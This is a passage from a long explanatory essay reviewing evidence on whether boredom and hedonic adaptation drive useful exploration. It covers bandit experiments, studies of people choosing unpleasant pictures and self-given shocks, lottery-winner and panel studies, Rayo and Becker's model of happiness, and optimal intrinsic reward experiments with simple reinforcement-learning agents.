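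Students who expected the video found the bandit games more boring than those who expected to count words. The researchers assigned the later tasks at random, so the expectation caused the difference. Agrawal and colleagues cite this result as evidence for opportunity cost. The published statistics imply that the expected task accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in boredom ratings, excluding the group that expected more bandit games. This is a large effect, but the estimate is imprecise because each group had only ten students.

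Students who were more bored also chose the less familiar arm more often. In games with six free choices, the statistics imply a correlation of about 0.39 between boredom and exploration. In games with one free choice, the correlation was about 0.23 and not statistically significant. We would expect a weaker correlation in the one-choice games if boredom encourages useful exploration, because a student with only one choice left can't use what they learn from exploring. But with about 35 students, the two correlations are too close for us to be confident that they differ.

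The link between boredom and exploration in this experiment is only correlational. The researchers report how exploration varied with students' ratings, but not whether the group expecting the video explored more than the group expecting to count words. A student who didn't care about the experiment might have been bored and also chosen carelessly, without the boredom causing the choices.

Even if boredom caused the extra exploration, it wasn't an accurate signal of the value of exploring the arms. The video would come after the bandit games whatever the students chose, so they couldn't use it to work out which arm gave higher rewards. Geana and colleagues suggest that people form a general estimate of how good their alternatives are and apply it to choices where it isn't relevant. If so, boredom would make someone restless within a task because of an opportunity outside it.

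### Directed and random exploration

A bored person might explore by seeking out what they know least about or by choosing less consistently. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* distinguishes directed exploration, which depends on how uncertain each option is, from random exploration, in which the agent sometimes picks an option that looks worse. The bonus in the upper confidence bound rule produces directed exploration.

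We can separate the two with a simple model of choice:

chance of choosing the less familiar arm = 1 / (1 + e^(−(D + B)/N))

D is how many points better the less familiar arm looks, B is a bonus that arm gets for being less familiar, and N is the amount of noise in the person's choices. The table shows the effect of adding a bonus or more noise.

| | Less familiar arm looks 10 points worse | Less familiar arm looks 10 points better |
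|---|---|---|
| No bonus, little noise (B = 0, N = 5) | 12% | 88% |
| Bonus, little noise (B = 10, N = 5) | 50% | 98% |
| No bonus, more noise (B = 0, N = 20) | 38% | 62% |

A bonus for the less familiar arm and added noise both make people choose that arm more often when it looks worse, so counting those choices alone can't show which change has occurred. When that arm looks better, the bonus makes people choose it even more often, while noise makes them choose it less.

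Geana and colleagues found that students who were more bored had both a larger bonus and more noise in the games with six free choices. Their exploration was therefore partly directed and partly random.

Random exploration can be useful because it requires almost no calculation and would eventually lead the player in the first example, who was stuck on the worse arm, to try the better one. Geana suggests that people may rely on it more when outcomes are highly variable, because the value of information is then harder to work out. But random choices can also come from inattention. A student who has stopped watching the payouts may press the other button and learn nothing from the result. If we only recorded the choice, we couldn't distinguish this from random exploration.

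*Boredom and curiosity* compares boredom to hunger, which almost any food can satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for a particular food. On this view, boredom pushes people away from situations that offer little information, and curiosity draws them to a specific source of it. If this is right, something other than boredom would have to determine where people look.

### Choosing something unpleasant

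If bored people will accept almost any change, they should sometimes choose an unpleasant one. *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) describes three experiments in which Shane Bench and Heather Lench tested this. They first bored 55 college students by repeatedly showing them neutral pictures. The students could then see more pictures like these or switch to unpleasant ones, such as cockroaches and dirty dishes. More than half switched, and the more bored students were more likely to switch. Boredom proneness didn't predict their choices, so the choices seem to have depended on how the students felt at the time.

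Unlike that experiment, one by Bench and Lench included a comparison group that wasn't bored. They randomly assigned 150 participants to view neutral pictures repeatedly for about 12 minutes or to see them briefly or not at all. Everyone then chose between a new set of neutral pictures and a new set of unpleasant ones. The bored group was more likely to choose the unpleasant set. It also reported a stronger desire for novelty, and that desire statistically accounted for part of the difference in choices. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is better evidence that boredom affects choice than the correlation in the bandit experiment.

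However, both sets of pictures were new, so participants could have seen something new without choosing cockroaches. Bench says that by "novel" he and Lench mean emotionally different from the person's current state, which is not the same as informative. The bored participants might have learned as much from unfamiliar neutral pictures, but they wanted something that would make them feel different.

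In the third experiment, 145 participants became bored looking at either pleasant or unpleasant pictures. They then chose among four new sets, one of which resembled what they had just seen. Over 70 percent chose a different kind of picture, but 75 percent would have done so if everyone had chosen at random. The direction of the switch is more informative. People who had seen pleasant pictures often chose more negative ones, and people who had seen unpleasant pictures tended to choose more positive ones. All the groups were bored, so this result doesn't show that people who weren't bored would have chosen differently.

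Dolan points out that each experiment measured a single choice, and that the researchers didn't check whether it relieved the boredom. People may have chosen the cockroaches, disliked them and remained bored.

*Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* reports four experiments in which people repeatedly chose between two buttons that produced sensory stimulation, one more monotonous than the other. People tended to avoid the monotonous button, and the paper identifies its lack of information as a main reason. This result is closer to the information theory of boredom than Bench and Lench's result is, although it concerns how varied the stimulation was rather than how useful.

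### Electric shocks

In a better-known example of people choosing something unpleasant, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014) left students alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment in detail. Fifty-five students first felt a mild electric shock, and 76 percent said they would pay to avoid another. During the 15 minutes they could press a button to shock themselves again, and 25 of the 55 did. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people find being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they prefer a shock.

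Most of those who pressed the button did so only once or twice. *Is thinking really aversive?* points out that nearly all the participants spent the vast majority of the time just thinking. Those who shocked themselves did not report significantly more boredom than those who didn't. When Wilson and colleagues asked the participants who had shocked themselves why they did it, most said they were interested in what the shock felt like or what it would do.

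To test the explanations against each other, Eder and colleagues first adjusted a shock for each of 70 people until it was slightly painful. They then gave each person four buttons. One gave this familiar shock, and the others gave a weaker shock, a stronger shock and a shock of random strength. Someone who only wanted a distraction from thinking should have chosen the weaker shock.

Sixty-two of the 70 people shocked themselves, with a median of ten shocks, and most tried all four types. In later experiments, people also gave themselves strong shocks when they could have pressed a button that gave a mild shock or none, and when the researchers had helped them think of pleasant things. Eder and colleagues conclude that curiosity explains the behavior better than a wish to escape from thinking.

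Trying all four buttons looks like exploration, and it gave participants some new information because they had felt only one of the shocks at its full experimental strength. But if they were particularly curious about uncertain shocks, they should have used the random button more than the others, and they didn't. People who were more bored gave themselves more shocks, with a correlation of about 0.31. Since they rated their boredom only after the 15 minutes, this doesn't show whether the boredom or the shocks came first. On average, they rated the period close to the middle of the boredom scale, so many of them may not have been very bored.

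### Mink in bare cages

An animal that lies still in its cage might be bored, apathetic or depressed. To tell these states apart, Meagher and Mason (2012) offered caged mink new things in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*. An apathetic animal should show little interest in anything. One with anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that often accompanies depression, should show less interest in rewards. A bored animal should show more interest in everything, including things it would normally avoid.

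Researchers tested 29 mink that had lived in two kinds of housing for about seven months. Sixteen had ordinary wire cages with a nest box. The other 13 could also enter a larger cage with running water, shelves and toys, where the researchers added new objects every month. The mink then encountered up to ten test items. Some were meant to be unpleasant, such as puffs of air and a glove used for handling. Others had no obvious importance to a mink, such as a maraca and a scented candle. A moving toothbrush served as a reward because mink like to chase it.

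Mink from the bare cages approached all three types of item sooner. They also spent more time looking at and touching the items overall, though for individual types the difference was significant only for the neutral items. They ate more treats too, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The pattern fits boredom rather than apathy or anhedonia. The two groups showed similar signs of fear, so greater fear can't explain it. The mink from bare cages also didn't eat more of their regular food, so they probably weren't hungrier.

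The comparison shows that housing affected the animals' interest in new things, but it is less certain that boredom caused the effect. A mink with few other things to do gives up little by investigating a candle, so it should explore more even if it does not feel bored. The mink in enriched cages had also seen new toys every month, so a plastic bottle may have seemed less novel to them.

Meagher and Mason also looked for signs of boredom in how the mink behaved before the tests. Mink that spent more time lying awake were more interested in the new items on some measures, while those that paced repeatedly were less interested. None of these relationships passed the stricter statistical test, so they need replication. If they are replicated, a still animal could be more bored than a restless one.

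Other animal studies conflict on whether bare housing increases exploration. *Early-life enrichment in American mink (Neogale vison)* cites studies in which enriched mink were less fearful and sometimes more exploratory. *Bored at home?* reviews 33 publications on novelty-seeking in laboratory rats and mice and finds no clear effect of enrichment. The results are hard to interpret partly because the usual tests also measure an animal's general activity.

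*Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task* describes an experiment that manipulated monotony more directly. Rats searched for food in sensory surroundings that either stayed the same or varied. Toward the end of the sessions, rats in the monotonous task made more contact with a box they had learned would return them to their home cage. This was the only measure on which the groups differed significantly. It suggests that the rats wanted to leave, but returning to a familiar cage isn't exploration.

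### People who are easily bored

Danckert argues in *Boredom* that people who are often bored do badly at both exploration and exploitation, although we might expect them to be good explorers if boredom leads to useful exploration. They fail to start activities and have trouble concentrating on the ones they do start, so they again face the difficulty of choosing something else.

Experiments on choice give this description some support. Among 404 people who chose repeatedly between two options online, those more prone to boredom switched more often from one trial to the next. Alternating between familiar options provides little new information, so their switching looks more like noise than directed exploration. In a separate experiment with 86 people, the more boredom-prone showed weaker brain responses to feedback about their choices, so they might learn less from what they try.

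These findings are correlational, so poor self-control could cause both frequent boredom and erratic choices. It's also unclear how well personality questionnaires predict exploration in general. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reported that people's exploration could be measured across different tasks, but found no relationship with their personality assessments.

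Passing boredom may still be useful to most people, even though easily bored people have difficulties. Constant boredom doesn't help a person tell when to look for something new, but occasional boredom could.

### Testing boredom as a cause

The best way to find out whether boredom causes exploration is to make some people bored and compare their choices with those of people who aren't. *Does boredom affect economic risk preferences* reports four experiments of this kind on gambling. In three, the researchers bored participants using previously validated methods, then gave them an investment game with real or hypothetical stakes. Participants became more bored but took no more risk. In the fourth, a boring video didn't change students' risk preferences either.

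These null results are evidence against the idea that boredom makes people want excitement of any kind. They are consistent with the idea that boredom signals the value of information, because people learn nothing from a gamble when they already know the odds. A bored person would therefore have no reason to prefer the gamble unless they enjoyed the risk.

Bench and Lench's second experiment is the strongest evidence that boredom causes people to seek change, but their participants had no use for anything they learned from the pictures. Geana and colleagues measured exploration that could be useful, but didn't show that boredom caused it. A better experiment would bore one randomly chosen group and then give everyone the same bandit games, some with one free choice and some with six. If boredom accurately signaled the value of exploring, the bored group would favor the less familiar arm more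 than the other group did, but only in the longer games. If boredom only made people restless, the bored group's choices would be more random in both lengths of game. The existing evidence makes it likely that boredom gets people to stop what they are doing, but much less certain that it leads them to anything useful.

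## Why do people get used to good fortune?

Boredom concerns what someone is doing now, while hedonic adaptation works over months or years. Adaptation can regulate exploration only if people actually adapt, and psychologists once thought they adapt almost completely. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) describes the hedonic treadmill as the classical view, but later evidence supports a much weaker claim.

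### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas and 29 people paralyzed in accidents. Everyone rated how happy they were and how much they enjoyed everyday events, such as talking with a friend, on a scale from 0 to 5.

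| | Lottery winners | Comparison group | Accident victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present happiness | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Pleasure in everyday events | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.48 |

The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and they enjoyed everyday events significantly less. The researchers had predicted both results. They expected winners to get used to the new pleasures that money bought and to find ordinary pleasures dull after the thrill of winning.

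The accident victims' average happiness rating was almost one point below the comparison group's, which is a large gap on a scale this short. People often wrongly retell the study as showing that paralyzed people are about as happy as anyone else.

The result for the winners is also weaker than it looks. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) converted it into an effect per $100,000 won and got 0.014 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.025. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average.) The average prize was worth about $1.18 million in 2011 dollars, so the data are compatible with winners being anywhere from 0.4 standard deviations less happy than other people to 0.7 happier, and the upper figure would be a substantial gain. The original study also compared different people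 at one time, so it didn't observe anyone getting used to their win.

### Marriage, unemployment and disability

Panel studies survey the same people year after year, so researchers can compare their life satisfaction before and after an event. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2002) used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people to study changes in marital status. On average, people reacted and then moved back toward their earlier level. But they differed greatly, and those who reacted most strongly at first were still far from their starting point years later. An average that returns to baseline may therefore include some people who stay more satisfied than before and others who stay less satisfied.

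In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) looked at more events in German data. Their results were consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off. Men, however, showed little adaptation to unemployment, so it may be easier to adapt to losing a job than to being without one.

Clark and colleagues also examined how satisfaction changes before an event. Couples may already be happier in the year before their wedding, so a researcher who used that year as the baseline would overstate how much of the gain disappears afterwards.

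Other panel studies have found lasting changes. *Testing Set-Point Theory in a Swiss National Sample* (Anusic, Yap and Lucas, 2014) found relatively long-lasting changes after marriage and disability. Yap, Anusic and Lucas studied marriage, childbirth, unemployment and widowhood in Britain and found that some changes lasted a very long time. Personality did not consistently explain who recovered from the stressful events.

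Studies disagree about whether marriage makes people more satisfied in the long run. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, Lucas concluded from German and British data that the boost disappears within a couple of years. Part of the disagreement may come from what married people's satisfaction is compared with. Life satisfaction can drift as people age, so a married person who is back at their old level may still be more satisfied than if they had stayed single.

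Repeated events provide another test of adaptation. In *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, Luhmann and Eid (2009) found that life satisfaction generally fell further with repeated unemployment, which they call sensitization. If people adapted to unemployment, we might expect a second spell to hurt less. With divorce, however, people were more satisfied the second time than the first.

In *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (2012), Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues combined results from 188 publications covering 65,911 people. They separated affective well-being (how often people have pleasant and unpleasant feelings) from cognitive well-being (how people judge their lives). For most of the eight events they studied, the effects on judgments were stronger and more consistent than the effects on feelings. They also found that the effects did not depend on whether an event was supposedly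 desirable, so there is no simple rule that people adapt to good events and not to bad ones.

### Winning money in Sweden

People who marry or lose their jobs differ from those who don't, and these differences can be hard to separate from the effects of the event. Lotteries avoid much of this problem. Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players, who had won $277 million in all, 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared players who had the same chance of each prize but won different amounts, so only luck determined who received more. The researchers published their analysis plan before they received any answers, which kept them from searching the data for a striking result.

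| Outcome | Effect per $100,000 won, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 |
| Overall life satisfaction | 0.037 |
| Happiness | 0.016 (not significant) |
| Mental health | 0.013 (not significant) |

Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.07 points on the survey's scale from 0 to 10. This effect is small, but it didn't fade. Among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, it was 0.058 standard deviations. Only satisfaction with finances declined with time since the win. The winners spent their money slowly, so most still had some of it.

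These results are strong evidence that people's judgments of their lives don't adapt completely to wealth. But they don't rule out a large early thrill that faded before the fifth year. PsyBlog's *This Is How Long Sadness Lasts After A Major Life Event* reports that, in a study led by Nathan Kettlewell, a major financial gain typically raised happiness for only about two years. An early peak followed by a small permanent gain would fit both findings.

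For the same reason, the small effect on happiness is not evidence of adaptation. The winners may have been delighted and then got used to being rich, or the money may never have made much difference to how they felt from day to day. Ratings from the first few months would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

### Changing the scale

A person's happiness rating can return to its old level even though the feeling has not. Suppose someone's days improve from a 6 out of 10 to an 8. After they spend some years among prosperous friends, a 10 means a much better life to them than it once did, so they give a 6 to days that feel as good as the ones they called an 8. Frederick and Loewenstein recognized that this change in how people use a scale can look like adaptation.

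If people adjusted how they use the rating scale after every lasting change in their lives, their ratings would always drift back. Ratings often remain low after unemployment or disability, so this adjustment can't be automatic. It could still account for some of the apparent adaptation to other events, such as marriage.

Measures that don't involve ratings can help. In earlier work on Swedish lottery players, the same team found that winning reduced the use of prescribed mental health drugs by about 0.023 standard deviations per $100,000, which is close to the small effect on reported mental health. If winners felt much better than they reported, we might expect a larger fall in drug use. But this measure would miss someone who went from contented to delighted, since they probably weren't taking the drugs before they won.

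Lindqvist and colleagues also checked whether their result depended on treating each step of the scale as equal. The effect on life satisfaction disappeared only when they gave extreme weight to differences at the very bottom. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on equal steps, but winners and other players may still mean different things by an 8.

If winners have become stricter judges, their true gain is larger than the survey suggests, so the objection makes a complete treadmill less plausible here. It also matters for exploration, because someone who feels as good as before but now expects more has a higher aspiration level (the standard against which an agent compares what it receives) and might look for something better.

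The claim that people always end up where they started is false, at least for how they judge their lives. Replication Index (2026) adds that it can't explain couples who live together happily for 50 years. Dézèque (2022), in *The influence of evolution on subjective well-being*, argues that researchers should abandon the original treadmill idea. On average, though, people do move some or all of the way back toward their earlier level of well-being after many events, at speeds that vary by event and person.

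### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Rayo and Becker (2005) suggest in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* that natural selection produced this degree of adaptation because happiness is a tool for ranking options, and it ranks them more accurately if it adjusts to circumstances.

The argument begins with a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. Her harvest depends on where she goes and on luck. No inherited instructions could cover every arrangement of trees and dangers, so it works better if she enjoys a good harvest and chooses for herself how to get one. She compares her options by how happy she expects each to make her.

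Two limits make this difficult. First, her happiness has a maximum and a minimum, because the body can produce only so much emotion. Second, she can't perceive small differences, so if two options differ in expected happiness by less than some threshold, she chooses between them at random.

Suppose her happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she can't notice differences smaller than 1 point. The table shows how happy each harvest makes her, depending on the range of food the scale covers.

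| Harvest | Scale covers 0 to 1,000 | Scale covers 450 to 550 | Scale covers 750 to 850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 units | 4.8 | 3 | 0 |
| 520 units | 5.2 | 7 | 0 |
| 800 units | 8.0 | 10 | 5 |
| 840 units | 8.4 | 10 | 9 |

With the widest scale, harvests of 480 and 520 are only 0.4 points apart, so she can't tell which is better. If the scale covers 450 to 550, they are 4 points apart and she can easily tell. However, this scale makes every harvest above 550 feel equally wonderful. If she moves to a valley where harvests are usually around 800, she needs the scale to move too. A harvest of 800, which would have delighted her before, then feels average. Rayo and Becker compare this to the pupil of an eye, which opens in the dark so that differences in brightness remain visible.

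Luck makes the best scale even narrower. Suppose each option's harvest follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 units. With the scale from 450 to 550, options averaging 480 and 520 now differ by only about 2.7 points in expected happiness, because many harvests fall outside the range. With a scale that jumps from 0 to 10 at 500 units, they differ by about 3.1 points, because the worse option passes 500 about 34 percent of the time and the better one about 66 percent.

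Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump of this kind is the best design in their model. As the smallest noticeable difference shrinks toward zero, the best place for the jump approaches the average harvest she would get by choosing well. The jump resembles a bonus that an employer pays only when a worker meets a target. The employer should set the target where a small change in effort most changes the worker's chance of meeting it.

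Real happiness doesn't jump from misery to bliss. In another version, Rayo and Becker replace the fixed limits with a neutral level of happiness and assume that departing from it burdens the body. The best happiness function is then smooth. If the burden grows with the square of the departure, happiness is the harvest minus the reference point, the same formula that described the salesman.

### How fast the reference point should move

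The reference point should equal the harvest that the hunter-gatherer can expect if she chooses well, so it has to depend on whatever information predicts that harvest. In one of Rayo and Becker's examples, changes in conditions last indefinitely, so each day's harvest is the previous day's plus an unpredictable change. The best reference point is then yesterday's harvest, which means she is happy only if today's is larger.

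If changes partly fade, the reference point should move only part of the way. Suppose someone typically harvests 500 and half of any surplus carries over to the next day. If she harvests 600 today, she should expect 550 tomorrow. If none of the surplus carries over, she should still expect 500 and has no reason to adapt. The right speed of adaptation depends on how long changes in circumstances usually last, so the speed might serve to keep expectations accurate.

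In this model, a permanent improvement has no lasting effect on average happiness. Once a person is choosing well, her happiness depends only on luck, and the effect of each lucky or unlucky day soon fades as her reference point adjusts.

Other people's harvests are informative too. If everyone gathers less during a drought, a gatherer learns more about her own choices by comparing her harvest with her neighbors' than by looking at hers alone. Rayo and Becker show that the best reference point takes into account her neighbors' present and past harvests. If a neighbor suddenly and permanently becomes richer, the gatherer will probably be less happy at first, even though her own income hasn't changed, and then get used to it.

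The model needs one more condition if she can foresee her own adaptation. When the reference point follows past harvests, gathering less today will make tomorrow's harvest feel better, so she might deliberately hold back. She has no such incentive if the reference point depends on what she could have gathered, since holding back doesn't change that. People may also not anticipate adaptation, which Rayo and Becker note is a common finding in psychology.

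Rayo and Becker's theory predicts that lasting wealth should do little for happiness, as in Sweden. It doesn't predict the lasting effect on life satisfaction, although they are mainly concerned with feelings. The theory might explain why men don't adapt to unemployment. The reference point follows what someone could get by choosing well, so an unemployed man who could find work should remain dissatisfied. Lasting dissatisfaction after a disability is harder to explain this way, because no choice will restore what the person has lost.

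### Past conditions and future ones

A rat that goes from large food rewards to small ones often works less hard for them than a rat that has only ever had small ones. A rat that goes from small rewards to large ones can work harder than a rat that has only ever had large ones. Psychologists call these contrast effects, and they can look irrational because the food is equally nourishing whatever the rat ate before.

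McNamara, Fawcett and Houston (2013), in *An adaptive response to uncertainty generates positive and negative contrast effects*, offer an explanation that doesn't assume that feelings have a limited range. In a world that changes unpredictably, past conditions are evidence about future ones, so an animal should consider them when deciding how hard to work now.

For example, suppose that because of predators, an animal can safely forage on only one of the next two days, and today offers 4 berries. An animal whose recent experience leads it to expect 8 berries tomorrow should rest today, while one that expects only 2 should forage now. The right response to the same 4 berries depends on past experience only because the animals don't know how many berries tomorrow will offer.

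In this example, the disappointed animal waits for conditions to improve rather than looking for a better place to forage. A drop in the appeal of the present option can therefore be useful without leading to exploration.

Mood may also indicate how conditions are changing. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) propose in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* that mood reflects whether recent outcomes have been better or worse than expected. Mood also affects how good the next outcome seems, which changes what a person learns from it.

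Mood could correct a weakness of trial-and-error learning, which is that estimates lag behind rewards that keep rising. Suppose that fruit trees yield one more piece of fruit each day, and that a learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new harvest. Its estimate will eventually be 10 pieces below each day's harvest. If a good mood makes each harvest seem larger by the average of the recent surprises, the estimate moves twice as far for the same surprise, so it falls only 5 pieces behind.

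Once the harvest stops increasing, the learner's estimate catches up, the surprises end and the good mood fades. The learner may even be disappointed for a while because its mood led it to expect too much. On this account, people stop enjoying good fortune because it is no longer improving. This resembles adaptation, but the benefit is faster learning while conditions are changing.

People could explore because things are going well, whereas the treadmill suggests that they explore because they have become dissatisfied. If spring improves every tree, someone who finds one tree surprisingly good has reason to think better of trees they haven't tried, and so to try them.

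### From comparing to searching

The hunter-gatherer in Rayo and Becker's model knows the probability of every possible harvest from every option. She would learn nothing by trying one, so the value of information is zero. The model explains why adaptation helps her choose among known options, but not why she would look for unknown ones.

Resetting the reference point doesn't change how the options rank either. Suppose someone has a job that pays 6 and could try another that they expect to pay 5. The table shows how each job's pay compares with their adaptation level before and after they get used to the current job.

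| | Adaptation level 4 | Adaptation level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Present job, pays 6 | +2 | 0 |
| Other job, expected to pay 5 | +1 | −1 |

The current job no longer feels good, but the other job has lost just as much appeal, so someone who compared the two would still stay.

Adaptation does make exploration more useful in one way. With the widest scale in the food example, someone used to 480 units who found a place yielding 520 wouldn't notice the improvement, so the discovery wouldn't change what they did. A scale centered on their present harvest would let them recognize a modest improvement and act on it. But they would still need some other reason to explore.

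We can supply this reason by assuming that people search whenever their present feeling is too low, without first comparing it with the alternatives. If this person looks for another job whenever the feeling falls below +1, they stay at +2 and start looking at 0. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the idea of satisficing, described a similar rule, in which people look for new options when their present one falls short of their aspiration level.

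This rule has a serious weakness. In the simplest model, adaptation eventually brings the feeling to 0 in any steady job, so the rule produces the same urge to search in the best job available as in the worst. Unlike the bonus in the upper confidence bound rule, this urge doesn't shrink as the person learns more. A permanent urge to search might be useful where conditions keep changing, which simulations can test, but it would waste effort in a stable world.

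People could also adapt to what they have but still judge alternatives by their old standard. Their current job would then feel like 0 while the other job still looked like +1, so they would switch. Here the switch is a mistake, because the new job pays less. But if they knew nothing about other jobs, the same error could lead them to try one that turned out to be better.

*(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) offers some evidence for this error. It compared the forecasts people made in the first interview after a major event with their life satisfaction five years later. The forecasts were systematically wrong, and the errors after marriage, widowhood, unemployment and disability seemed to come at least partly from adaptation that people hadn't foreseen.

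When people don't foresee that they will adapt, they may also explore less. Although they have a stronger reason to pursue a promotion if they overestimate how long it will please them, they also have a stronger reason to avoid risks, including trying something unfamiliar, if they overestimate how long a failure will hurt.

### Does adaptation make people strive?

Dissatisfied people tend to change their circumstances. Kaiser, Hennecke and Luhmann (2020), in *The interplay of domain- and life satisfaction in predicting life events*, used German panel data to predict who would change jobs or move home in the following year. On a scale from 0 to 10, each extra point of job satisfaction went with about 21 percent lower odds of changing jobs, and each extra point of housing satisfaction went with about 16 percent lower odds of moving. Someone three points less satisfied with their job than a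 colleague would therefore have about twice the odds of changing it.

Among people equally satisfied with their jobs, those who were more satisfied with their lives overall were slightly more likely to change jobs. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people who are satisfied with their lives have more resources to make a change. The pattern for moving home was similar but weaker, and mostly not statistically significant. Knowing how often people felt happy, angry, worried or sad did not significantly improve predictions of either event.

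If adaptation makes people look for something better, it probably does so by making them less satisfied with a particular part of life. An overall return to a hedonic baseline might have little effect. If so, people with a higher baseline might still make changes, as long as they could tell which parts of their lives were unsatisfactory.

The German data don't show that adaptation caused the dissatisfaction. Employees may become less satisfied with a job because they have got used to it or because the job has got worse. Kaiser and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't tell which changes people had chosen. They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers manipulated people's life satisfaction and found that those with low satisfaction wanted change more. This is better evidence that dissatisfaction motivates people, although people may not act on a desire for change, and the dissatisfaction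 in the experiment didn't come from adaptation.

To test whether adaptation causes striving, researchers would have to follow people whose circumstances improved and then stayed the same. If it does, the people whose satisfaction fell fastest should be the first to start looking for something better.

The study of Swedish lottery players comes close to this test. Winners worked somewhat less than other players, by roughly the same amount in each of the years that followed. If getting used to wealth had made them want more, we might have expected them to gradually return to their old hours. But their life satisfaction didn't fade during the survey period either, so they may have adapted too little for this to happen.

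Adaptation to misfortune could discourage exploration. The player stuck on the worse arm of the bandit would benefit from staying disappointed, because disappointment would be a reason to try the other arm. A player who got used to poor payouts would lose that reason. Similarly, an employee who has got used to a bad job may be less likely to leave it, even if better ones are available.

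## Do artificial learners do better when they habituate and compare?

Rayo and Becker's hunter-gatherer already knew the odds of every harvest, so we can't use their model to tell whether adaptation helps an agent that still has to learn how good its options are. Researchers can test this by giving one artificial learner the objective reward and another a subjective reward that fades with familiarity or depends on a comparison, then measuring how much objective reward each collects.

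### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out a framework for such tests, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. In this optimal reward framework, a designer chooses the subjective reward that an agent learns from, as natural selection does for animals. The designer looks for

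best reward = the r that maximizes the average objective reward collected over a lifetime by this agent when it learns from r

where the average is over all the environments the agent might face. To find it, the designer simulates the agent with one candidate after another and keeps the candidate that earns the most. The plain objective reward is among the candidates, so the best reward can't do worse than it. The simulations show whether any candidate does better.

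In one experiment, Singh and colleagues put learners in a grid with two boxes that held food only in the last 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than just being hungry. Learners with this reward practiced opening boxes before the food appeared, so they were ready when it did. Singh and colleagues also searched for the best reward that depended only on whether the learner had just eaten. That reward included a small penalty for every hungry step, which made places the learner had tried look worse than places it hadn't.

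In another experiment, a simulated bird lived in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird couldn't see a worm until it reached it. It planned its moves using a model of the grid, but the model kept no record of which corridors it had just checked. The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken lately:

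bonus = 1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The bonus is 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten.

Over 10,000 steps, a bird with plain reward ate 1.1 worms on average. It got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5, and a bird with the best reward, which gave the bonus nearly seven times as much weight as eating, ate 408.7. The bonus resembles boredom in that it makes whatever the bird has just done less attractive. It also never wears off, which suits a world where the worm keeps moving.

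### What happens without the limits

The bird needed the bonus because it couldn't remember where it had looked. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested how the benefit depends on such limits. They let the bird see the worm from anywhere but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst starting point, it had to look eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm.

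A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. A bird that planned eight or more steps ahead already behaved as well as possible with plain reward. Between these extremes, the recency bonus helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never benefits from a subjective reward that differs from the designer's objective. Their evidence comes from small grids. They reason that if an agent can already find the behavior that earns the most objective reward, giving it a different goal can't improve its behavior and may make it worse. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would leave more descendants if it cared only about descendants than if it also cared about food and sex.

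Planning far ahead does not remove every limit, though. When Sorg and colleagues let the bird plan as far as it liked but hid the worm again, it ate 0.075 worms per step with the best reward and almost none with plain reward. A bird that also kept track of where the worm might be ate 0.115 per step, about 55 percent more than the bird with the bonus. It still had to check unvisited corridors, but it did so as part of its own plan. An agent without the relevant limits would therefore keep exploring without needing a separate signal to make it do so.

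Real agents always have limits. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* gives a short lifetime as one, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) lists computation, representation and the amount of data. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), summarizing the framework, notes that the optimal reward depends on what the environments have in common and on the agent that learns from it. A signal that helps one learner may therefore be useless to a better one in the same environment.

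### A reward with three parts

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the framework to ask whether a designer would give an agent something like human habituation and comparison. Their subjective reward is

f = w1 × r + w2 × (r − Q) + w3 × (r − ρ)

where r is the objective reward and Q is what the agent currently expects from the action it has just taken. The aspiration level, ρ, is a fixed standard that the designer supplies. The three weights lie between 0 and 1. The expectation term, r − Q, models habituation. As the agent comes to expect a reward, Q rises and the same reward adds less. The comparison term, r − ρ, doesn't fade in this way unless the designer changes the aspiration.

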